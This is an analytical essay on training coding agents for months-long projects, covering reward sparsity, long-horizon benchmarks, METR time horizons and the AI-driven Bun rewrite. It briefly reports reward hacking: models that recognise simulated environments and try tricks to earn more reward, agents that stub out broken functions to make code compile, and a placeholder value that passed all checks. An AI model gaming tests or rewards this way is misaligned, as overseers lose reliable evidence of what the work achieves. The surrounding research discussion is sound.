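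A real three-month project is an extreme case of the same problem. Distinguishing a design that leads to success 60% of the time from one that leads to success 50% of the time takes about 200 pairs of continuations, as calculated in the section on noise. That would be 400 three-month projects, all starting from the same point with equivalent colleagues and customers. A critic, as in SAO, would remove the need for a group, but it could learn to predict the results of three-month projects only from completed ones.

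If the whole project fits into a sandbox, developers can copy it as often as they like. Cassano mentions requesting 100,000 virtual machines at once for training, so 128 copies of a project is a small number. The hard part is simulating everything that isn't code. A simulated customer may accept things a real customer would reject, and Cassano says models sometimes recognize a simulated environment and try tricks that earn more reward. A longer simulation with more simulated people gives a model more opportunities to try such tricks.

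### What a final test misses

Suppose an agent fixes a bug with "-1:30" in the date library by adding a special case for strings that start with a minus sign. All the tests pass, and the attempt gets a reward of 1. Over the next few months, the maintainers ask for support for seconds, adding and subtracting durations, and a second input format. If each of these needs its own special case for negative values, the first fix has made all of them harder. Representing every duration as one signed number would have avoided this, but the original fix would have earned the same reward.

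A developer can make the reward reflect such choices by continuing the attempt through later changes and testing the code after each one. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-CI*, propose a score that does this. Let a<sub>i</sub> be the progress toward the target version after round i, from −1 (every test that passed at the start is now broken) to 1 (all target tests pass). The score is a weighted average:

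$$e=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\gamma^i a_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\gamma^i},\qquad \gamma\ge 1$$

Here γ is at least 1, unlike a discount factor, so later rounds count at least as much as earlier ones. Suppose one agent starts well but then struggles to build on its own code, scoring 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, while another improves from 0.3 to 0.5 to 0.7. Both average 0.5 with γ = 1, but with γ = 2 the first gets 0.46 and the second 0.59.

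Chen and colleagues designed this score for evaluation. If it were used as a training reward, including more later changes in each attempt would make the reward reflect the original design better, but it would also put more steps between the design and the reward, making credit assignment harder. A developer who wants to teach good architecture with an outcome reward therefore has to make attempts longer on purpose.

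Changing requirements make the final outcome a less reliable measure of the agent's work. If the customer changes the specification in the second month, work that was correct in the first month may count against the agent at the end. A colleague can also introduce a bug that fails the final test, or hide the agent's mistake by fixing it. This added noise averages out only over many projects.

Colleagues also have to read and accept the code, and ordinary tests don't measure whether they would. *Introducing FrontierCode*, by Cognition, which sells a coding agent, describes a benchmark in which a solution fails if it violates any criterion that a maintainer would require for approval in code review. On the 50 hardest tasks, the best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 13.4%, and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%. A reward based on such criteria could cover some of what tests miss, and it would be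 available as soon as the agent submits a change.

### How agents cope with their own earlier code

Benchmarks with larger tasks don't necessarily test the effects of earlier decisions. *SWE-EVO* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025) has 48 tasks, each of which requires making all the changes between two releases of a Python project, in an average of 21 files. GPT-5.2 solved 22.9% of them, compared with 72.8% of SWE-bench Verified. The paper's summary gives 25% as the best result, but its results table lists 39.6% for GLM-4.7 in one of the two agent frameworks. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) cites a similar drop for GPT-5 as evidence that solving isolated issues doesn't show that an agent can plan over a long period or preserve earlier behavior. But SWE-EVO tests only the final version, and its tasks are much larger than those in SWE-bench Verified, so the drop doesn't show whether early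 decisions caused later failures.

*SWE-Milestone* tests this more directly. It contains 98 pieces of work, called milestones, from seven projects in five programming languages. Some milestones become available only after the agent has submitted the ones they depend on. The agent builds each milestone on its own previous work in the continuous setting, and on the original developers' code in the independent setting. Both settings use the same milestones, so comparing them isolates the effect of the agent's earlier work.

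The score combines how many of the required tests the agent fixes with how well it avoids breaking others. Scores were above 80% in the independent setting, but the highest score in the continuous setting was 38.0%, by Claude Opus 4.6. On the machine learning library scikit-learn, Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 93.2% to 21.1%. No agent fully completed more than 13.4% of the milestones in the continuous setting, and most of the completed milestones came early in the sequence.

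Deng and colleagues found that the better agents kept adding new features at a nearly constant rate, but the growing number of things they had broken held them back. Later failures increasingly came from earlier mistakes that the agent had not repaired, so a single bad change could hurt many milestones. For credit assignment, this means the harmful step may come hundreds of turns before the failure that reveals it.

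*SWE-CI* supports the same conclusion. Its 100 tasks cover an average of 233 days and 71 commits of real history. In each of up to 20 rounds, one agent compares the current code with the target version's tests and writes up to five requirements, which another agent implements. Most of the 20 models avoided breaking previously passing tests in fewer than a quarter of the tasks, and only two, both Claude Opus models, did so in more than half. However, the target version is fixed from the start, so the tasks involve repeated changes to the code but not to the goal.

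In both benchmarks, the agent starts with code that people designed. In *SlopCodeBench*, Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) argue that this hides the problems caused by an agent's own architecture. Their benchmark has 36 problems with 196 specifications in total. For each problem, the agent starts from an empty folder and receives the specifications one at a time. Each describes only what the program should do, and the agent never sees the tests. At each new stage, the agent gets its old code but not its old conversation. One problem asks for a code search tool that handles Python files. The second specification adds JavaScript and C++, the third adds searches by code structure, and the fifth adds Go, Rust and Java. An agent that builds Python's rules into the core of the program has to rewrite much of it later.

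In the original evaluation of 15 models, GPT-5.5 did best, passing all current and earlier tests at 14.8% of stages. No agent solved any problem from beginning to end. Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, an updated leaderboard, lists GPT-6 Astra at 16.3%, which is only three more stages out of 196. This measure is strict, because an unrepaired mistake at the second stage makes every later stage fail. If only the tests for the new features count, the best result is 32.1%, for GPT-5.6 Sol.

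Orlanski and colleagues also measured *erosion*, the share of a program's complexity that sits in functions with many branches, with large functions counting for more. Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' attempts and in 53% of 473 human-written Python repositories. The agents' average erosion was 0.68, twice the human average. In one attempt by Claude Opus 4.7, the program's main function grew from 38 to 240 lines over eight stages because the agent kept adding nearly identical branches for new options.

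Erosion could serve as an intermediate reward because a program can measure it after every edit, but rewarding low erosion might produce cleaner code that works less often. When the researchers told GPT-5.5 to avoid verbose and over-engineered code, average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, but the share of stages that passed every test also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. Later stages may also be harder in themselves, and the main experiments, unlike *SWE-Milestone*, don't compare the agent's own code with a clean starting point.

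All three benchmarks show that developers can remove some of the delay. If someone has already collected months of later requests, an agent can face the consequences of its design within hours. Developers could then train agents on these consequences, although the recorded requests stay the same whatever the agent builds, and running them still makes each attempt longer.

### Can a sparse reward scale to millions of tokens?

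Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, presents both sides of the dispute over using a single final reward for much longer attempts. When he wrote, training used about 10,000 to 100,000 tokens per answer, and he considered attempts of 1 million to 100 million tokens. At 2,000 tokens per step, those attempts would take 500 to 50,000 steps.

Lambert bases his case for scaling partly on mathematics and short coding problems. Many researchers had expected models to need rewards for intermediate steps, but simply scaling up training on final answers worked better. Longer attempts would require algorithms that can distribute credit over millions of tokens and tolerate very stale data. Lambert thinks the learning signal should work and that both obstacles could be overcome, as earlier ones were. He also notes that reinforcement learning is easier to spread over several data centers than pretraining,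 because its parts need to communicate less often. His main concern about sparse rewards is that training could change many intermediate tokens in ways that raise the reward but are hard to detect.

Against this, Lambert argues that nobody has shown how to set up rewards that make a model much better at very long tasks. OpenAI's Deep Research, a product that searches the web and writes reports, generates millions of tokens per query. OpenAI says it trained the system on browsing and programming tasks with the same methods as its reasoning model o1. Lambert infers that this training made the model more reliable at the individual parts of a long job, and that the rest of the improvement came from prompting and longer running times. He adds that reinforcement learning usually needs many tries at a problem, which become harder to provide as problems get harder. He is slightly pessimistic on balance,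 and compares the longest tasks to complex robotics, where training the whole behavior from a final reward isn't the leading method.

Simple methods won in mathematics under conditions that don't hold at the upper end of Lambert's range, so their success there is weaker evidence for long projects than it looks. A mathematics problem takes minutes, has an answer that a program can check, and allows hundreds of attempts. At 50,000 steps, the toy calculation for a single important choice gives 200,000 attempts per update, or 20 trillion tokens.

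Other researchers expect intermediate supervision to remain necessary, or have built it into their methods. Cui and colleagues reward progress on files and tests, and Cursor added hints at individual faulty steps when training Composer 2.5. Lambert himself, replying to a reader on Interconnects, expected "more intermediate supervision" because people will also use the model for the intermediate parts of long tasks. He added that he didn't know what the laboratories were doing and that his comment didn't make much sense as written. Training with and without intermediate rewards reached similar scores on tasks of about 100 steps, but those results don't show whether much longer projects need such rewards.

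A decisive experiment would train the same model on attempts of several million tokens, once with only a final reward and once with intermediate rewards, using the same amount of computation. No one has published such a comparison. Laboratories don't publish the length of their longest training attempts either. Cassano comes closest to doing so in the Sequoia interview, where he says that Cursor pushes attempts "to millions of tokens" during reinforcement learning by having the model summarize its own work. That would reach the lower end of Lambert's range, but Cassano gives no maximum, typical length, or success rate at that length. He confirms that credit assignment gets harder as attempts get longer and that Cursor uses "a bunch of tricks" to deal with it. He declined to answer when the interviewer asked about the reward signal and how to get more information out of a long attempt.

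## Can training on shorter tasks substitute for training on months-long ones?

Developers may never need to reward an attempt that lasts for months. A three-month project consists of much shorter pieces of work, such as reading unfamiliar code, planning a change, checking the result and recovering from a mistake. These also occur in tasks of a few hours, where attempts take less time and compute and succeed often enough for a model to learn from them. A model that had mastered this work on short tasks, and could keep good notes from one piece to the next, might finish a long project without ever having been rewarded for one. Human engineers manage long projects with little practice at them, since nobody completes more than about four three-month projects a year.

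The objection is that the value of some decisions becomes clear only late in a project. In the date library, for example, the agent could add a special case for negative durations or redesign the code around one signed number. Training on short tasks can even reinforce the worse choice. Suppose the special case takes three steps, the redesign takes 15, and each step has a 1% chance of an error that the agent doesn't repair. The special case then passes 97% of the time and the redesign 86%, so training favors the special case.

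Defenders of short tasks can reply that models already learn in pretraining why special cases are a bad idea, because programmers have written a great deal about it. But training on short tasks rewards adding special cases, which could undo what the model learned. Developers could also build short tasks that start just before the consequences of a bad design appear, but these would teach an agent to cope with a bad design rather than avoid one. The dispute is therefore about how much of a long project depends on such design decisions, and whether an agent can learn to make them well without attempting long projects.

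### Chaining short problems into long ones

In *H1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) tested transfer from short to long tasks in mathematics. They linked school-level word problems from the GSM8K collection so that the answer to each problem supplies a number for the next. In one chain, a babysitter's pay of $10 sets the price of a wallet at $100. The buyer is $5 short, and 5 becomes the number of pages in a letter that someone writes to two friends twice a week. The final answer is the number of pages written in a year, 1,040. The model sees all the problems at once and earns a reward only if its final answer is right.

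Qwen2.5-3B, a small model with 3 billion parameters, trained first on single problems, then on chains of two, and so on up to five, with 200 updates at each stage. The table shows how often it solved new chains of each length, compared with models trained with the same amount of computation on other mixes.

| Training | 1 problem | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.8% | 35.1% | 20.1% | 6.7% | 3.6% | 0.0% |
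| Single problems only | 86.8% | 37.1% | 21.4% | 6.7% | 3.9% | 0.0% |
| Chains of five only | 82.7% | 43.4% | 20.4% | 3.2% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| Random mix of lengths | 82.8% | 12.7% | 2.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Growing chains, up to four | 85.5% | 57.1% | 40.1% | 18.2% | 9.2% | 1.7% |
| Growing chains, up to five | 86.0% | 58.5% | 36.4% | 18.8% | 9.8% | 2.2% |

Training on progressively longer chains almost tripled success at lengths four and five, and the model also solved a few chains of eight. Training only on chains of five failed, probably because too few groups of attempts contained a success to learn from. The untrained model solved 3.6% of these chains, so at most 25% of groups of eight attempts would contain a success. Four stages of training on shorter chains raised the success rate to 9.2% and that maximum to 54%.

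Practice on chains of five then added only 0.6 points, so nearly all of the improvement at that length came from training on shorter ones. It seems to have come from the early links. Success on chains of five was 53% of success on chains of four before training, 51% after four stages and 52% at the end. The model got the first four problems right more often but was no better at adding a fifth. (This is a rough estimate, because the test chains of different lengths may contain different problems.)

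Motwani and colleagues also dispute the compounding formula. If errors were independent, a model that solves 82.8% of single problems would solve 39% of chains of five, more than ten times the measured rate. They infer that long chains require skills that a model can't learn from single problems, such as keeping track of intermediate results. The size of the gap supports this, although some of the gap may arise because a substituted number makes a familiar problem awkward. The poor result of single-problem training is weaker evidence. It raised accuracy on single problems by only four percentage points, which by the compounding formula should have raised success on chains of three from 20.1% to about 23%, close to the measured 21.4%.

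The random mix did worse than no training, which suggests that something went wrong in that run. Pu and colleagues mixed easy and hard tasks in every update on AppWorld, and their model improved a great deal. The experiment with growing chains therefore shows that the method works, but not whether the order is essential.

Motwani and colleagues tested whether training had added new ability by giving each model up to 128 tries at chains of six, seven and eight problems. The model trained on single problems performed about as well as the untrained one, while the model trained on growing chains stayed well ahead of both. This is stronger evidence of new ability than Pu and colleagues' comparison, which allowed the untrained model four tries. Some of the skill carried over to other tasks. Accuracy rose from 5.1% to 10.5% on AIME 2024, compared with 6.9% after ordinary training on GSM8K, and from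 22.9% to 47.1% on logic puzzles. Accuracy on geometry fell slightly.

### Why the chains have to keep growing

The paper explains these results with a simple model. Let p be the probability of solving a problem on its own, and σ<sub>j</sub> the probability of also handling whatever is special about position j, such as carrying the right number forward. A chain of h problems succeeds with probability

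$$s_h=\prod_{j=1}^{h}p\,\sigma_j,\qquad \sigma_1=1$$

The number of attempts needed for a useful update is proportional to 1/s<sub>h</sub>, where s<sub>h</sub> is the chance of completing all h links in a chain. If each link succeeds 80% of the time, 1/s<sub>h</sub> is 87 for 20 links, about 7,500 for 40 and about 5 billion for 100. If the chain instead grows during training, the model masters each position before the next one is added, so most attempts reach the newest link. The model has even odds of completing h links when its failure rate per link is about 0.69/h. The number of attempts per update then grows in proportion to h/0.69, which is 29, 58 and 144 for the same lengths. Rewarding every step would give the same improvement.

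This theory doesn't support stopping at short tasks. It assumes that practice on shorter chains can't improve σ at later positions, so the chains have to grow to the target length, which for three-month projects means training on three-month projects. Lengthening the chains gradually makes success common enough to learn from, but it doesn't shorten the wait for a result or reduce the computation per attempt at full length. The theory also assumes that the model forgets nothing it has mastered, which wasn't true of Liu and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter agent.

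Motwani and colleagues found that training can work with fairly few long examples. They compared four training programs with the same total number of chains but different shares of long ones. Shifting the mix moderately toward short chains did not reduce accuracy, although the model had to train on more tokens overall. This is slight evidence for the hope, raised in connection with Cotra's formula, that a model trained on many short samples might then need only a few long ones.

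Unlike a software project, these chains require no planning, because the prompt lists the problems in order. Each problem also has one right answer, which stays right whatever comes later in the chain. The experiment therefore tests careful execution and involves no design decisions like those in the date library. The increase in length is also modest, since chains of eight are 1.6 times as long as chains of five, while a three-month project is 13 times as long as a one-week task.

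### Execution without planning

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* measured execution even more directly, by giving models a dictionary that assigns a number to each word. At every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total, which required no outside knowledge or planning. Qwen3-32B made almost no mistakes on the first turn, but its chance of still having a perfect record fell below 50% within 15 turns.

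Larger models could keep going for longer, but errors in their history still led to more errors. Letting models think before answering fixed this. In the study's single-turn test, DeepSeek-V3 failed at four additions without thinking, while its thinking version, R1, managed more than 100 and GPT-5 more than 2,100. Developers have since replaced all these models, so the numbers are dated, but they show that a general improvement in reasoning can increase the number of steps a model carries out by orders of magnitude.

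If long projects fail mainly through slips, that favors training on short tasks, since practice on hour-long tasks can also make slips rarer. But the researchers deliberately supplied the plan, so they didn't test whether an agent would choose a good one.

### What METR's time horizons reveal

METR tracks the length of the tasks that agents can complete, using estimates of how long each task takes a human expert. It fits a curve to an agent's success at different lengths. The agent's 50% time horizon is the length at which this curve crosses 50%, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains.

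METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that the margin of error ran from 5 to 66 hours. Claude Mythos Preview then reached at least 16 hours. According to The Decoder, METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it was using, because only five of the 228 took people that long.

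*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents METR's newer measurements, which include much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks of about one work week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. These figures are third-hand and should be treated with caution. If they are right and the trend continues, the horizon will reach three months of work in a little over a year.

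Even an exact measurement of a model's horizon wouldn't show how developers had trained it. A longer horizon may come from longer training attempts, but also from fewer errors per step, a larger model, more thinking before each action or better summaries. By the compounding formula, a developer who keeps training attempts short and halves the error rate every 3.6 months gets the same exponential curve as one whose gains come from increasingly long attempts. Separating the two explanations would require training copies of one model with different limits on attempt length and comparing their horizons, much as Motwani and colleagues did with chains.

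The November measurements hint at which abilities carry over. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an MIT Technology Review article, reports that models did worse on tasks that require judgment than on coding. When METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff found none of them useful. The article notes that reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. This fits the objection to short tasks, but a new evaluation is hard to grade even without a delay, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of delay.

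Another METR experiment suggests that quick feedback isn't enough either. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test based on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Human contributors needed roughly $2,500 worth of work for each 1% gain in speed. METR let six models spend up to $10,000 per run, and the best two, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, gained about 1% and 1.5%. For every model, people were the better value above some budget between $0 and $3,300. A timer can check each idea in this contest, so late results can't fully explain the agents' weakness. METR stresses that the human cost is very uncertain, and newer models may do better.

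### A year of work in eleven days

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a large project that agents finished. In May 2026, copies of a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 translated Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, from the programming language Zig into Rust. They translated 535,496 lines in 11 days, and one engineer, Jarred Sumner, supervised them. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. The work cost around $165,000 at list prices. Sumner created Bun and works for Anthropic, which owns it.

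No single attempt had to last the full 11 days. About 50 automated workflows assigned small jobs, such as translating one file or fixing its errors, to up to 64 copies of Claude working at the same time. The agents wrote 690 million tokens, including reviews, or roughly 100,000 per committed change. The project shows that a year of human work can sometimes consist entirely of short tasks.

Nearly every job came with quick feedback. The old file showed what the new one had to do. Two other copies of Claude reviewed each change without seeing the reasoning of the copy that wrote it, under instructions to find out why the change was wrong. The first full translation took about two days, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, and none of it worked. The compiler then listed about 16,000 errors, which the workflow grouped by file. Bun's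 own test suite then provided over a million checks. The suite is written in TypeScript, so it works regardless of the language Bun is written in. Within two days of the first complete test run, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23.

A port with an existing test suite is an unusually favorable case, because over the previous five years people had already made most of the decisions whose value shows late. Sumner made the two largest remaining ones, which were to translate everything at once and to stay as close as possible to the old code. The main structural change, splitting the program into about 100 separately compiled parts, did cause delayed trouble. Sumner had prepared the old code for the split, but not enough, and the agents had to untangle circular dependencies after translating the files.

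He also stepped in when the process went wrong. Early on, agents working in the same folder disrupted one another with commands that set aside or discarded uncommitted changes. Later, when their task was to make everything compile, they replaced broken functions with empty stubs. Both times, Sumner changed the instructions for all the agents instead of repairing the code by hand.

The finished port passed every test on six platforms but still contained 19 known regressions, which the team has since fixed. In one, an agent used a placeholder of 64 for a block size that should have been as high as 2,048, leaving the correct value for a later phase. This reduced the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded the new limit. The shortcut passed review, compilation and all the tests, so a reward based on those checks would have reinforced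 it.

### How often people still intervene

Most work doesn't come with a finished example and a million checks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) examines the tasks that the company's researchers give to coding agents. Over the preceding six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. An automated classifier made these judgments, and OpenAI excluded tasks whose outcome was unclear. Some of the tasks might have succeeded without the intervention.

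A November sequel, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), reports how often agents succeed on their own. From March to October, the estimated rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing code for the systems that run finished models. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026), OpenAI cautioned that part of the increase may reflect changes in what researchers choose to delegate.

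These rates are much lower than you would expect from METR's horizons. A model that completes half of all week-long tasks should complete well over half of those that take four to eight hours, yet OpenAI's agents completed about a third. The likely reason is that the tasks are of different kinds. Lee notes that METR's tasks are well-defined, self-contained and easy to check, while real work often depends on other people and on changing goals. METR (2026) warned in January that horizons differ between domains by orders of magnitude.

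Whether training on short tasks is enough depends partly on what the interventions corrected. If researchers mostly fixed slips or supplied missing facts, more practice on short tasks should make interventions rarer. But if they mostly redirected the work, they were making decisions that short tasks may not teach. OpenAI doesn't report how many interventions were of each kind. It does report that high-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote, so its success rates come mostly from work whose direction people had already decided.
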